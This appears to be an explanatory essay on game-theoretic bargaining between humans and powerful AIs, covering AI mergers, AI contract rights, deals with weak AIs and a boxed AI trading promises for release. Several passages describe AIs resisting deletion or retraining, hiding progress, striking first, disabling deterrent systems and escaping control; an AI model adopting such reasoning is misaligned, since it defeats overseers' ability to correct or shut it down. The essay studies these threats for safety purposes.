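In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that people can't count on rival AIs to protect them. They say superintelligences could keep the peace with each other without including humans, who would have little to offer them.

The best reply is that an AI that helps rob the weak may be the next victim. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a response that partly agrees with Hanson, begins with the simple case of a creature that has the power to take human property. The creature would seem to gain by taking it if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the humans would produce with it. The danger of setting a precedent adds to that cost.

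Suppose ten equally strong AIs each own 9 per cent of all resources, and humans own the other 10 per cent. If the AIs seize the human share and divide it equally, each will have 10 per cent. But an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount should refuse if the seizure would add more than a 10 per cent risk of losing everything in a later seizure. If humans owned only 1 per cent, an added risk of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter it, so humans would be safer owning a small share than a large one.

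This protection depends on the AIs fearing that if humans are robbed, they could be next. They could reduce that fear by agreeing that every AI keeps its property and no human does, since the two groups are easy to tell apart. A merger would remove the fear entirely, because the successor would have no stronger AI left to worry about. The argument therefore offers some hope if many AIs stay separate, but very little if they merge.

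### The disadvantage of an AI that people can switch off

Dai doubts that an AI open to human correction could merge with one that is not. His second point is that developers who build the safer, correctable kind may therefore see their system lose to others that can merge.

How much the AI left out of a merger loses depends on how strength affects the odds of winning, as it did for the staple AI when its two rivals merged. If the three AIs are equally strong and people can switch off the one left out, its chance against the merged pair is one in three when the odds are proportional to strength, but one in five when they are proportional to strength squared (α = 2).

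The AI's overseers could give up the off switch in return for a share of the successor's goals, but they would then have no way to correct a mistake. They could also divide territory with the other AIs instead of merging. The AI would remain under human control within its own territory, and the other AIs would need to know only that neither it nor its overseers would cross the border. Division takes more resources than a merger because somebody has to guard the border, so Dai's worry remains, but a controllable AI need not be left without any deal.

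### Humans as one of the parties

People might also bargain for themselves. Goldstein applies the theory of war between states to humans and AIs with broadly human abilities, and expects private information and commitment problems to be especially serious. The two sides may analyse the same evidence differently, and people cannot easily see how an AI reaches its decisions. Humans and AIs may also lack focal points, solutions that each side chooses because it expects the other to choose them. Two armies might both stop at a river without discussing it, but humans and AIs have no history of such limits.

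In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an example in which each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. Each side can expect, on average, 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that.

An expected shift in power could ruin this peace, as the paperclip AI's new factories did. If everyone expects the AIs' chance of winning to rise to 90 per cent next year, humans will be able to get at most 28 per cent by agreement then, so they do better to attack today. The AIs therefore have a reason to hide their progress or strike first.

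To address these problems, Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, designing AIs to be more like humans, and letting them take part in democratic politics. A cap would help most in the example above. If the AIs' chance of winning rose only to 60 per cent, humans could still get up to 52 per cent next year and would have no reason to attack.

A reader of Goldstein's summary on LessWrong objected that disaster from AI might resemble an asteroid strike, where negotiation is impossible, more than a quarrel between rivals. Working out how ants might negotiate with humans would solve only a small part of the ants' problem. The theory does assume that both sides can hurt each other, so it has little to offer people facing an AI they cannot hurt.

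### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Goldstein and Salib, a law professor, accept this limit. They set aside AIs that people can easily control and AIs that could crush humanity with almost no losses of their own. Their proposal covers the wide range in between, where an AI has its own goals, can plan, and might win or lose a war.

Under present law, such an AI is the property of the company that developed it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI cannot pursue its goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist, and the authorities would help the company. Salib and Goldstein model the result with invented payoffs, listing the AI's payoff first.

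| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the disarmament game, so both sides attack. An attack here means an attempt to defeat the other side permanently, since a survivor could retaliate. The threat of punishment is no further deterrent to the AI, because it already expects people to delete it.

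Giving AIs a right not to be deleted may not be enough to prevent conflict. In one version, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough to raise its payoff from 0 to 1,500, leaving themselves 3,500. The AI then prefers obedience to mutual war, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 and humans at least 3,000, which is more than the total. Every improvement in the AI's treatment also lowers the humans' payoff, so the AI has reason to doubt that the improvement will last.

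Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to fight, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts and the other party. But a court could enforce a series of separate sales, such as one vaccine and then another.

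In the paper's model, each sale gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 sales, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Neither has to trust the other to be kind, since both do better by continuing to trade. The paper supports this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today, and in one experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

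### Can trade last long enough?

The calculation gives a sale in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting, or counting later gains for less, would generally just require more sales. But steep enough discounting could make any number of sales insufficient. If there is a constant chance d that each sale will be the last, the two sides can expect 1/d sales, worth 3/d to each of them. This exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. With one sale a day, peace would hold at a yearly risk of up to about 20 per cent that trade will end. With one a week, it would hold only up to about 3 per cent. Peace could withstand larger risks if trade grew more valuable over time.

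A known end date would be worse. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. If both sides could predict when human work would become worthless, peace would unravel backwards from that date, as it did for the language models that knew their game had ten rounds.

Even when trade is worth more than conquest, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only peaceful one. The next table uses the payoffs above to show how sure each side must be that the other will stay peaceful before it chooses peace itself.

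| Value of continued trade to each side | Highest chance of an attack at which peace is still the better choice |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 15,000 | 91% |

Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could make a weak AI work for nothing, so paying it would be a costly sign that they intend to cooperate. A law would also coordinate millions of people who might otherwise each treat AIs in their own way.

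People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could sell their labor because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. Their example is an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at everything, including repairing its own computers. If it has too few chips, any computing time it spends controlling a repair robot is time not spent searching for primes, so it may gain by hiring a human to do the repairs.

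This works only while people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve.

The problem is wider than energy, because comparative advantage shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them. Suppose a person's work is worth 6 a year to the AI after wages, and the land and power that keep the person alive would be worth 10 a year to it. The AI gains from the trade, but it would gain more by taking the land and power unless that cost it more than 4 a year. In the long run, people's safety would depend more on how much damage they could do than on how useful they were.

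Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to keep that damage high. An off switch that worked only some of the time could still deter an attack. People could also build a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AIs took over, which might hurt the AIs much more than it hurt people. If this reduced the AI's payoff from a surprise attack to below 3,000, the AI would prefer peace even without trade, as long as humans left it alone too. But the AI would have a strong reason to find and disable the system first.

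Rights could also make an AI more dangerous by letting it earn money and buy power. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts can fine it for breaking rules. They would restrict investment in weapons and unsupervised self-improvement, and they oppose giving AIs full privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

Their model treats all AIs as a single player, which hides the problem that Dai raised. Suppose humans have a strength of 50 and ten separate AIs have 5 each. If α is 2, any one AI has about a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity, so trade looks attractive to it. If all ten merge, their chance is 50 per cent. A government that gave AIs contract rights would therefore need to control mergers between them before they could combine in secret, much as competition authorities control mergers between companies.

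### Deals with an AI that is still weak

Humans have the most leverage while they own the computers and can still switch an AI off. They could offer it computing time, money or a promise to preserve a copy of it. In return, it might admit that its goals differ from its developers', help find the cause, or give up an attempt to escape.

Waiting increases the share that an AI would require in such a deal. The next table shows the smallest share of all resources that an AI would accept for not attempting a takeover, if it would get nothing after a failed attempt.

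| AI's chance of taking over | Values resources in proportion to their amount | Values them by their square root | Square root, with an even chance that humans break their promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 36% |

If it values resources in proportion to their amount, even the first AI in the table would ask for 2 per cent of everything, which is far more than any company can promise. Early deals are realistic mainly with AIs that have modest aims or that value extra resources less as they gain more.

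An AI would have good reason to doubt the offer. As Salib and Goldstein point out, its owner can break any promise to it, confiscate whatever it earns and threaten to delete it. Developers also test AIs in invented situations, so it might take a real offer for another test. A developer could reduce these doubts by paying for small services first, never making false offers in tests, and giving control of the money to an independent trustee.

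People would have more trouble believing the AI. Soares imagines a paperclip AI locked in a box that promises its captors half the universe if they release it. If they judge it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word, they might think an expected quarter of the universe is a good deal. But they would also release a treacherous AI that looks the same to them, and it would keep everything. An honest AI can expect to get more than a treacherous one only if people would be less than half as likely to release the treacherous one.

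A smaller demand is easier to enforce. If people asked for a tenth of the universe, the AI would gain by being honest as long as inspection made people more than 10 per cent less likely to release a dishonest AI than an honest one. This still assumes that the AI can bind itself, since once it is free it would gain by breaking its promise whatever share it had offered.

Soares adds that if other developers are close behind, the AI could bargain with the next AI to be released, which might ask for less than people do. He also argues that people who understood an AI well enough to check such a promise could probably build one that shared their goals, and would not need the bargain. His argument is strong against releasing a superintelligence because of what it promises, but much weaker against paying a less capable AI for work that people can check before they pay.

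### An AI that bargains for people

People who cannot check a superintelligence's promises might have an aligned AI do it for them. This AI could inspect a joint successor and take part in the AIs' negotiations. Its power would give the other AIs a reason to include human interests in the deal, even if people had no power of their own.

The aligned AI would still have to choose the right kind of deal. Suppose the value people place on resources grows with the square root of the amount, a paperclip AI's grows in proportion to the amount, and the aligned AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war that would do no damage. If the two AIs merge into a successor that maximizes the sum of these values, weighted 0.1 for people and 0.9 for the paperclip AI, people get only about 0.3 per cent of all resources. The aligned AI should refuse, because a 10 per cent chance of winning everything is worth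 as much to it as a guaranteed 1 per cent. Dividing the resources according to each side's chance of winning would give people 10 per cent.

The aligned AI's concern for people could also weaken its position. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 0.05 in resources by fighting. Only the aligned AI counts the deaths and suffering a war would cause. For simplicity, both value resources in proportion to their amount.

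| Value the aligned AI places on avoiding harm to people | Least share it will accept | Its share under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

In the last row, the likely winner gets barely a third. Elara-3 made a similar concession when it gave up three quarters of space to avoid a war. The rival can improve its terms further by making a war deadlier for people, such as by putting its data centres in large cities.

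The aligned AI could commit beforehand to bargain as though it placed no value on avoiding harm, and insist on 0.60. If the rival believed this, people would get a larger share and the rival would have no reason to endanger them. If it did not, the aligned AI would have to abandon its commitment or fight a war it considered far worse than the deal it had refused.
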